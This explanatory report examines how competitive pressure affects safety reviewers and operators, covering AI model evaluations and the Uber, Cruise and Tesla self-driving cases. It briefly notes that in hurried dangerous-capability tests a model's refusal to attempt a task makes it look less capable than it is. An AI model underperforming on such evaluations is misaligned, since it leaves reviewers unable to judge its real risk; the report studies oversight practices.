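# Safety staffing and internal safety review under competitive pressure in AI and vehicle development

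## Safety review, safety operators and the pressure to launch

Companies that build AI models and self-driving vehicles employ some people to find dangers in a product before release, and others to monitor it while it runs and take over when it fails. Both groups cost money, and either can delay a launch. Space agencies, aircraft makers, airlines, railways and nuclear plants have employed such people for much longer, so there is more evidence from those industries of how approaching deadlines affect safety staff. A company whose competitor is about to launch may cut, rush or overrule its safety staff. It may also leave them alone because it decides that an accident at that point would be especially damaging.

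### Reviewers and operators

In an internal safety review, a company's own staff judge whether a product is safe enough to train, test or launch. Reviewers at an AI company test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards against such uses hold up under attack. Reviewers at an aircraft maker judge whether a design meets the safety rules. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the reviewers' verdict.

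During operation, a safety operator watches an automated vehicle, usually from the driver's seat, and must take control if it makes a mistake. Remote assistance staff advise or direct a driverless vehicle that is stuck or cannot handle a situation on its own. An AI developer can also employ people to monitor how customers use its model and to respond when something goes wrong.

Safety review mostly delays launch, while safety operators must be paid for every hour the product runs. A company that keeps one operator in each car needs ten times as many when it goes from 50 cars to 500. Pressure to match a rival's launch date therefore falls mainly on reviewers, and pressure to match its lower prices falls mainly on operators. The purpose of a self-driving vehicle is to do without the operator, so a falling number of operators can mean that the vehicles have improved or that the company has lost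 patience, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four things a company can cut

The number of people is the most visible aspect of safety staffing. Independence, which is harder to see from outside, is the extent to which reviewers can reach and report a finding without the people responsible for the schedule controlling their pay, job, information or verdict. Resourcing covers staff and money, as well as the time and computing power that determine how much testing reviewers can do. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to halt a test, training run or launch.

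Any of them can shrink while the rest stay the same. Suppose a company is about to launch an AI model when a rival announces its own launch date. The company could then change its review in any of the following ways.

| Version of the review | Reviewers | Working days | Test runs | Reviewers report to | Who can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | The board | Head of safety |
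| Fewer people | 4 | 60 | 1,000 | The board | Head of safety |
| Less time | 24 | 5 | 1,000 | The board | Head of safety |
| Less computing power | 12 | 60 | 100 | The board | Head of safety |
| Less independence | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | Head of product | Head of safety |
| No stop authority | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | The board | Head of product |

Doubling the safety team while cutting its review time is the change most likely to mislead outsiders, because the company could truthfully announce the larger team. Twelve people working 60 days provide 720 person-days of review, while 24 people working five days provide 120, a sixth as much. The loss is greater than these figures show, because a test that takes three weeks to run will not finish in one, however many people work on it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for makers of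 the most advanced AI models, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests of serious risks. Companies that sign it also undertake to give their testers adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

Computing power matters because many faults are rare. If a dangerous fault appears on average once in 300 runs, a thousand runs have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once, and a hundred runs about a 28% chance. Reviewers with the smaller budget would therefore miss it about seven times in ten and report in good faith that they had found no danger. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that such a result does not show that the danger is low, because bugs often evade testers who lack access or resources. Mistakes in a hurried test also tend to favour launching, because a software bug in the test, or a model's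 refusal to attempt a task, makes the model look less capable than it is, and testers need time to notice.

The same review team may find the same fault whether it reports to the board or to the head of product, but in the second case the board hears about it from someone with an interest in launching. Other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide about it, which can help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI companies' safety policies. One way to do this is to have an internal audit unit, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that such units are standard in listed companies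 and financial firms. Of the twelve AI companies, seven scored 0% for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. The scores rate only written policies, and a company could do more than its policy describes. Schuett argues for such a unit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) but warns that senior management can capture it.

Companies that sign the European code commit to deciding for themselves whether to go ahead with a model, based on their own assessment of its risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The authority to stop a launch therefore depends on who inside the company makes that decision and whether others can overrule it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies should govern systems they use internally, argues that even an oversight board of outsiders is worth little if others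 can disband or overrule it, and cites OpenAI's previous board as an example. In a hypothetical company, the head of safety might keep the title, the staff and a signature line on the launch form while the head of product makes the final decision.

Headcount is the easiest of these measures to check from outside a company, but that is a poor reason to rely on it, because it leaves out time, computing power and workload. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days; a team that stays the same size while releases come twice as often has half as long for each one. Headcount also ignores differences in expertise. The European code lists a doctorate, or three years' work in a directly relevant field, among the signs of a qualified tester, so a company that replaces five such people with ten beginners has a bigger but quite possibly worse team. A company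 can also change its safety headcount by moving staff into or out of a department with "safety" in its name, without changing anyone's work.

### Why a rival's date can lead to cuts

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the first company to market may secure scarce hardware, data and talent, and win customers who would later find it inconvenient to switch. The company keeps those gains, but other people bear part of the harm from a fault. A car with bad brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians.

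An example with invented numbers shows how a rival can lead a company to skip safety testing. Suppose one more month of testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. That month is worth $100 million to society as a whole. But the company would pay for only $2 billion of the damage, with victims and the public bearing the rest, so the month is worth only $20 million to the company. With no rival, the delay costs it $5 million in late sales, and it does the testing. With a rival about to launch, the delay costs it $50 million, because customers sign up elsewhere and do not come back, so it skips the testing. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless, and the danger is the same in both cases.

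Askell and colleagues argue that when one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals expect to fall behind and so have a reason to cut their own safety spending. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem, and formal race models express it in equations. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off in today's industry, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

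A company in a hurry to launch has the most reason to skip the most informative safety checks. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, which look for dangerous abilities, with audits of governance, which look at committees and decision rights. Model audits give the strongest direct evidence of danger, but they also cost the most and cause the most delay, because the release has to wait for them. Governance audits add paperwork but cause very little delay, so a company can keep doing them however strong the competition.

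According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough, but this claim needs cases to support it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Racing between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity rating, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but judged users and the general public most exposed to them. These ratings measure the experts' concern, not what happened to safety review at any company.

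### The case that competition rewards safety

The opposing argument is that competition makes caution more valuable, because customers scared away by an accident can switch to a rival. A bad enough accident can also bring lawsuits, invite harsh regulation and put the company out of business.

Askell and colleagues accept much of this. Customers, courts and regulators all give companies reasons to make safe products, and being first may not be an advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear, and some business scholars think they often do better. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet competition has not led them to sell unsafe medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation and liability make established industries pay for more of the harm they do. In the invented example, raising the company's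 share of the damage from $2 billion to $6 billion makes the extra month worth $60 million to it, enough to justify the testing even with the rival about to launch. A company with a long lead over its competitors also has less reason to trade safety for speed.

The threat of ruin is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, though. A company worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, and past that point it has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $10 billion of harm or $100 billion. Askell and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is the strongest objection to the optimistic case because it applies most to the largest accidents. The optimistic case also requires buyers to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and few can judge a complex AI model any better than they can judge the software in an aircraft. Finally, an early launch brings in revenue this year,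 whereas an accident may come later or never.

In theory, competition may or may not reduce safety. It should do least damage where companies pay for the harm they cause and customers can foresee that harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a study of ways that AI could cause catastrophe, similarly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it did so must show it in the particular setting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) surveys earlier experiments and reports that competitive pressure prompted riskier choices in some contexts but not in others.

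### Reading the cases

A company that cuts its testing during a race may have done so for another reason. If its testing window falls from 60 days to five in the same month that a rival launches, that might also be the month when investors stopped paying or engineers finished automating the slowest tests. Better evidence that the rival caused the cut would be a message giving the rival's date as the reason, or a similar company without a rival that kept its 60 days. Real cases rarely offer such clear evidence. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article, quotes a sentence in which the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 listed "resource constraints, fluctuating priorities, schedule pressures" along with several other causes of the accident. The list doesn't show how much each one contributed.

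Schedule pressure can come from a rival, a customer, investors or the company itself. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme was under pressure to meet a date set by the construction of the International Space Station. Such cases show how deadlines affect safety staff, but they are evidence about competition only if deadlines driven by rivals have the same effect as other deadlines.

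A usable case needs a pressing deadline and some record of what happened to the safety staff. Accident investigations, regulators' files, press reports and companies' own disclosures provide some cases from self-driving cars, spaceflight, aviation, railways, nuclear power and AI development. Many of the most detailed records exist because something went badly wrong, which skews the sample. Suppose 100 launches follow a shortened review, 100 follow a full review, and four in each group end in accidents. Investigators would find that half of the eight accidents followed a shortened review and rightly criticise it, even though shortening the review made no difference to the accident rate. They could miss this because nobody writes reports on the 96 hurried launches that went well.

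The sample can also mislead in the other direction. Investigators respond to an aircraft crash within hours, but harm from an AI model may be spread thinly over many people or appear years later, and may never be investigated. Bengio and colleagues find that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well AI companies' safety practices work. The absence of known accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI company than for an airline.

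## Uber's change from two test operators to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing was driving itself when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator was alone in the car and was looking down, with a television show playing on her phone. Until about five months earlier, Uber had put two people in each test car.

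The fullest account of the crash, and of the staffing cut before it, is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency's investigators had the car's sensor data, video from inside the car, the operator's phone records and interviews with staff.

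### Two jobs become one

When the operator joined Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in June 2017, each car on a test drive carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and kept hands and feet hovering over the controls. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual that the car or other road users did. The tagger also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document from the same investigation.

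Uber then fitted a tablet to the dashboard so that an operator could log an event with one or two touches while the car was moving. In September and October 2017 it merged the two jobs into one. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do while watching the road, and that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars.

At the time of the crash, the Tempe site had 40 test cars, 16 supervisors and 254 operators in ten shift teams. The number of operators limited how much testing Uber could do each day. A team of 25 could crew 12 cars in pairs or 25 cars singly, so removing the second operator roughly doubled the number of cars each team could run without hiring anyone.

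The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified tagging, but found that the lone operator had more to do than before and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. For example, after an operator took over from the software, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, and Uber wanted the operator to press one to record how serious the event had been.

### Who was in charge of safety

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. It had a technical team called System Safety, according to the NTSB background document. Uber gave the safety manager's duties to the head of operations, who had no safety management experience. The person responsible for keeping the test cars running therefore also had to judge whether it was safe to run them, and so had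 very little independence as a reviewer.

Uber's supervision of the operators was also weak. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the videos. Uber could not document how often it made spot-checks, and said that it usually made them only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it is not known how many others it missed. Using a phone at the wheel was a firing offence under Uber's disciplinary policy, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and sent the other nine for retraining.

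Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched video of the operator before the night of the Tempe crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but an operator working alone has no colleague in the car to notice phone use. The change to one operator therefore weakened peer reporting, one of the few checks that cost the company nothing.

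Arizona's rules did not make up for any of this. The state required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but not from companies that kept an operator in the car, and Uber sent nothing. The exemption did not depend on how many operators were in the car or whether they were attentive.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its sensors first detected the woman, who was crossing from the left. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did after that.

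| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
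| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None | Operator turns the wheel |

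The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no apparent direction of travel. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although operators encountered jaywalkers on test drives and Uber trained them to respond. The operator's job was to handle the hazards that the software could not.

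With 1.2 seconds left, the software had no room to steer around the pedestrian and would have had to brake harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During the pause the software could check that the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, but the operator got no warning that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software was to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

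Removing the pause alone would not have saved the woman, because Uber also limited how fast the braking force could build up. By rough arithmetic from the NTSB's figures, a car that began to brake 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would have lost about 10 mph by the time it hit her, compared with the 4 mph the real car lost.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set these to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how the woman walked in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results may overstate how well the system would have worked, because Volvo was testing its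 own product and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a crash dummy, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

With the Volvo system off and Uber's own braking restricted, avoiding a crash depended on the operator. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She had spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact.

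### Automation complacency

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watching a usually reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aircraft crashes, simulated industrial control rooms and the grounding of a passenger ship. People get worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode.

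The operator in the crash chose to stream a television show at work, against a clear rule, and the NTSB described her long look away from the road as deliberate. Her case alone may therefore reveal little about lone operators in general. The 18 operators Uber had already caught are stronger evidence of a wider problem, because Uber had barely checked. Research on vigilance also gives a company good reason to expect some operators to lose attention, whatever its rules say.

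Uber's cars were not especially reliable, however, so the theory fits the case less well than the NTSB suggested. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software disengaged and sounded an alert, and the operator took over three seconds later, so she evidently still responded when alerted. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and nothing else in the car prompted her to look up.

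### Was Uber racing Waymo?

The NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's distraction and to what it called Uber's inadequate safety culture. It did not name competition as a cause, and the evidence that Uber was racing its competitors comes from journalists.

Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that the New York Times found Uber had cut its test crews from two operators to one despite some employees' safety concerns, and that it planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. The Times reporter, Daisuke Wakabayashi, told Cheddar that Uber was years behind Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, and was "racing to catch up". According to figures relayed by 12 News, a Phoenix broadcaster, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions,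 while Waymo said its cars in California went about 5,600 miles between interventions.

That comparison overstates the gap. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* noted in an earlier comparison that Google's figures left out routine handovers, which Google put at "many thousands" a year. Google reported 124 interventions at a rate that implies about 620,000 miles. With 10,000 routine handovers as well, its cars would have averaged one about every 60 miles. Uber was probably still behind, but nobody can say how far without knowing what each company counted.

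The most pressing deadline may have come from inside Uber. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit, according to the Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The Arizona team saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical chance to show progress, and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. A rival's lead could easily make a loss-making unit look like a bad investment, so pressure from management is hard to separate from pressure from competitors. But employees who fear that their chief executive will close their project have a reason to rush even if no rival is about to launch.

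Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the unit's leaders to warn that the software was dangerous and that Uber had not properly trained some of its back-up drivers. Efrati first reported the warning in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. The email also went to company lawyers (Fortune, 2018). Miller asked Uber to put a co-driver back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). He also wanted a smaller fleet and wanted lower-level staff to be able to stop testing (The Drive, *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*). Executives reportedly ignored him, and he left three days after sending the email. Uber did not answer the allegations directly.

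Miller's claim that Uber's cars had accidents nearly every other day is hard to reconcile with the official record. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, or roughly one every two weeks, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller may have counted minor scrapes or cars under manual control, or the rate may have risen as the fleet grew. His email is still strong evidence that he asked for the second operator back before anyone had died.

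Miller's warning also conflicts with the explanation that Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave in a statement attached to the agency's report. Landsberg thought Uber had dropped the second operator because testing was going so well, and he called this complacency too. If the cars were failing as often as Miller and the Times reported, that strengthens the case for haste over overconfidence. Uber's stated wish for more test cars fits haste, although a company with no rivals would also want to test faster. In November 2017, about a month after the merger, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development, which suggests it cared about more than appearing to be first. The cut helped Uber test faster at a time when it was behind its rivals, and I think a link between the two is plausible but unproven.

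### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB concluded that Uber's change from two operators to one had removed a safeguard and made the remaining operator's job harder. Its formal statement of probable cause listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, but not the staffing change. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

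A second operator could have helped by seeing the woman and shouting. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her, on a lit road with nothing blocking the view. At the full braking that police measured there, it could have stopped in about 72 feet, so the driver had to brake within about 2.6 seconds of leaving the curve to stop in time. The NTSB used a more cautious figure of 1.9 seconds. If the passenger had taken a second and a half to see the woman and shout, and the driver had taken as long again to look up and brake, the car would have hit her at a little under 30 mph instead of 39. A passenger typing on a laptop at that moment would have helped less.

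A second operator would probably have made more difference much earlier in the drive, because the driver would have been less likely to stream a television show for 39 minutes beside a colleague whom Uber had asked to report rule-breaking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe. However, the 18 phone offences date from both before and after Uber merged the two roles, and the NTSB did not say how many came from each period. If most of them happened with a second operator in the car, that person's presence was not much of a deterrent.

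A second operator would probably have prevented the death, mainly by keeping the first one off her phone. Uber also had ways to protect the pedestrian without paying a second operator, such as keeping Volvo's emergency braking on or watching the videos it was already recording of its operators. Cutting to one operator was dangerous largely because Uber had already weakened its other safeguards. The same cut would have been much less risky in a car with working emergency brakes and a monitored driver. Airlines and railways face a similar decision when they propose to run with one person in the cockpit or cab.

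### After the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber closed the Tempe operation in May and dismissed the staff. It resumed testing in December 2018, after nine months off the road, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph.

Uber again put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road, for at most four hours a shift, down from a limit of ten hours of driving. The other handled the tagging and acted as a second pair of eyes. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. Its engineers also worked with Volvo to change the radar frequencies so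 that both braking systems could run together. This suggests that Uber could have resolved the conflict between the systems earlier instead of switching Volvo's off.

In the change most relevant to internal review, Uber set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager and moved operational safety and training into it, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing. Miller had asked for more, since someone else would still decide whether to halt. Uber also began to build a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and told the NTSB in May 2019 that completing it could take four or five years.

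The NTSB recommended that Uber finish that system. It also wanted the federal road safety regulator to require a safety report from every company testing on public roads, and to evaluate the reports. The reports were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its rules, and another company could still test there as Uber had.

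Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which officials said the crash had strongly influenced, called for a second operator or extra training for a lone one at speeds above 25 mph. The state's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one and kept two operators in their cars, so competition had evidently not made a second operator unaffordable for them. It is less clear whether they kept two because of the guidance, the Tempe crash or ordinary caution. Companies such as Waymo later began to run cars with nobody inside, so the choice was no longer only between one operator and two.

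The NTSB does not decide legal responsibility, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from prosecutors in Tempe's county, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

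## Removing the human operator at Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Uber's rivals Waymo, Tesla and Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled, later removed the last operator from the car while competing to launch driverless taxis. All three kept remote staff to help cars in difficulty.

The companies have good reasons to remove the operator. A taxi that carries an employee on every trip costs about as much to run as an ordinary taxi, so a self-driving service that needs one has little commercial advantage. A bored operator is also a weak safeguard, as the crash in Tempe showed. And if the software crashes less often than people do, each year of delay means more people are hurt by human drivers.

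The argument for removing the operator depends on knowing that the software is ready. A good crash record with an operator on board does not establish that, because the operator may have prevented crashes. The company also has to count how often operators took over and estimate what would have happened if they had not. Waymo published such an analysis in October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, covered 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without, and used simulation to replay the moments when an operator had stepped in. They counted 18 real collisions and 29 simulated ones, none likely to cause severe injury. Waymo was assessing its own vehicles, but publishing the analysis let outsiders see what it had counted.

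### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

An operator in the car can brake within a second or two of seeing a hazard, whereas a remote assistant usually responds only after the car requests help. At an unusual road closure, for example, the car slows or stops and sends live video with its request. The assistant answers a question or suggests a route, and the software can follow or reject the advice.

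Remote assistance works when the software detects its own uncertainty and calls for help. It offers no protection when the software misinterprets a hazard and carries on, because the car then does not request help. It therefore replaces only part of the operator's job, and the software has to do the rest.

Remote assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour day or night shifts, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the company's letter to the US Senate. After the Tempe crash, Uber's drivers could watch the road for at most four hours. An assistant who only answers requests has less need of unbroken attention than a driver watching the road, but starts each request without having seen what led up to it. Aurora says it designs its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

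In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, including Aurora, Tesla and Waymo, to ask about their remote staff. His office reported the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. May Mobility, a shuttle company, argued that the figures could mislead because the companies count these interventions in different ways. That is a fair reason not to rank the companies by these figures, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator.

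All seven also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. However, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The software requests help when it cannot interpret a scene, so it is often poorly equipped to evaluate the advice it receives.

Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as well as give it advice. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey's staff its average or maximum delay.

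### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023 Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars in San Francisco. On 10 August California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let both companies charge fares at all hours across the city. The city's fire and transport departments had objected, partly because stalled cars had blocked emergency crews. Eight days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. The company continued to expand in other cities.

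In the spring, Cruise had publicly reported that its cars were in about half as many collisions over their first million driverless miles as it expected of human drivers in similar conditions. A million miles provides some evidence about minor collisions but very little about rare, severe ones.

On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Few human drivers in the Cruise car's position could have avoided hitting her, but an operator in the seat would very probably have known she was under the car and kept it still.

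Cruise's handling of the crash also damaged the company. GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interfered with the playback, and nobody told the officials about the dragging. Cruise also kept giving journalists an account that omitted it.

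The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. That last finding calls for some caution, because the lawyers were working for the companies under investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The safety finding had reached many people inside Cruise within hours, but the people in charge of relations with regulators failed to pass it on.

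The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. In early November the New York Times reported that 1.5 workers had supported each car and that staff had stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. People inside the company also told the paper that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo. Cruise replied through CNBC that its cars called for help every four or five miles and that one remote assistant covered every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The two staffing figures are not directly comparable because the newspaper counted the whole operations staff. Vogt added that cars were receiving remote help 2–4% of the time, which would have kept an assistant with 15 to 20 cars busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift.

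Vogt resigned that November. Cruise dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its workforce in December, and a year later GM stopped funding the taxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise failed while Waymo kept growing, which gives some support to the view that careless companies lose out to competitors, but the risk of failure had not slowed Cruise down beforehand.

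### Tesla's monitors leave the car

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor, an employee in the front passenger seat who was supposed to intervene when needed. Fortune (2025) reported that before Tesla's July results, investors most wanted to know how soon the service could grow. It also noted that Tesla had not yet driven an unsupervised mile and was trying to overtake Waymo. In October, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that he expected to remove the monitors from large parts of Austin by the end of the year.

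Tesla began testing cars without a monitor in December 2025 and gave its first rides without one on 22 January 2026. Only a few cars ran this way at first, and observers saw other vehicles following them, as Geo News reported in *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. People in a following car can call for help or deal with the aftermath of a crash, but they cannot reach the brake of the car in front.

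Little public evidence supported removing the monitors when Tesla did so. Around the end of October 2025, Tesla's cars had crashed about once every 62,500 miles with monitors on board, by Electrek's calculation. By mid-January they had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000, according to Fortune (2026). The number of crashes is small and many were minor, but the figures show no improvement in the months before Tesla removed the monitors. Tesla had not disclosed how often monitors prevented crashes, which would have shown how safely the cars could drive alone. It may have had convincing internal data.

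By August 2026 Tesla's Austin fleet seemed to be running without any monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals for a monitor to use. By 3 December Tesla was running driverless cars in eight cities and had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to a Tesla investor's notes that Freedom Bunker published in *SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, Tesla still had to keep a safety driver as of October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

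Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla had to expand carefully and check that its cars could handle dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings, as 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026). He also said that when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla staff drive it remotely like a radio-controlled car.

### What Tesla publishes and what it withholds

Tesla's safety page covers 3.1 million miles driven with no employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. It lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, 4.1 with airbag deployments and 0.52 involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

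If Tesla's cars were only as safe as those human drivers, they would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes, so that record is impressive if Tesla counted crashes the same way for its cars and for the human drivers. They would have had about a 60% chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist, so that record is almost no evidence that the cars are safer. In July, when Tesla was advertising 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding any injury crash.

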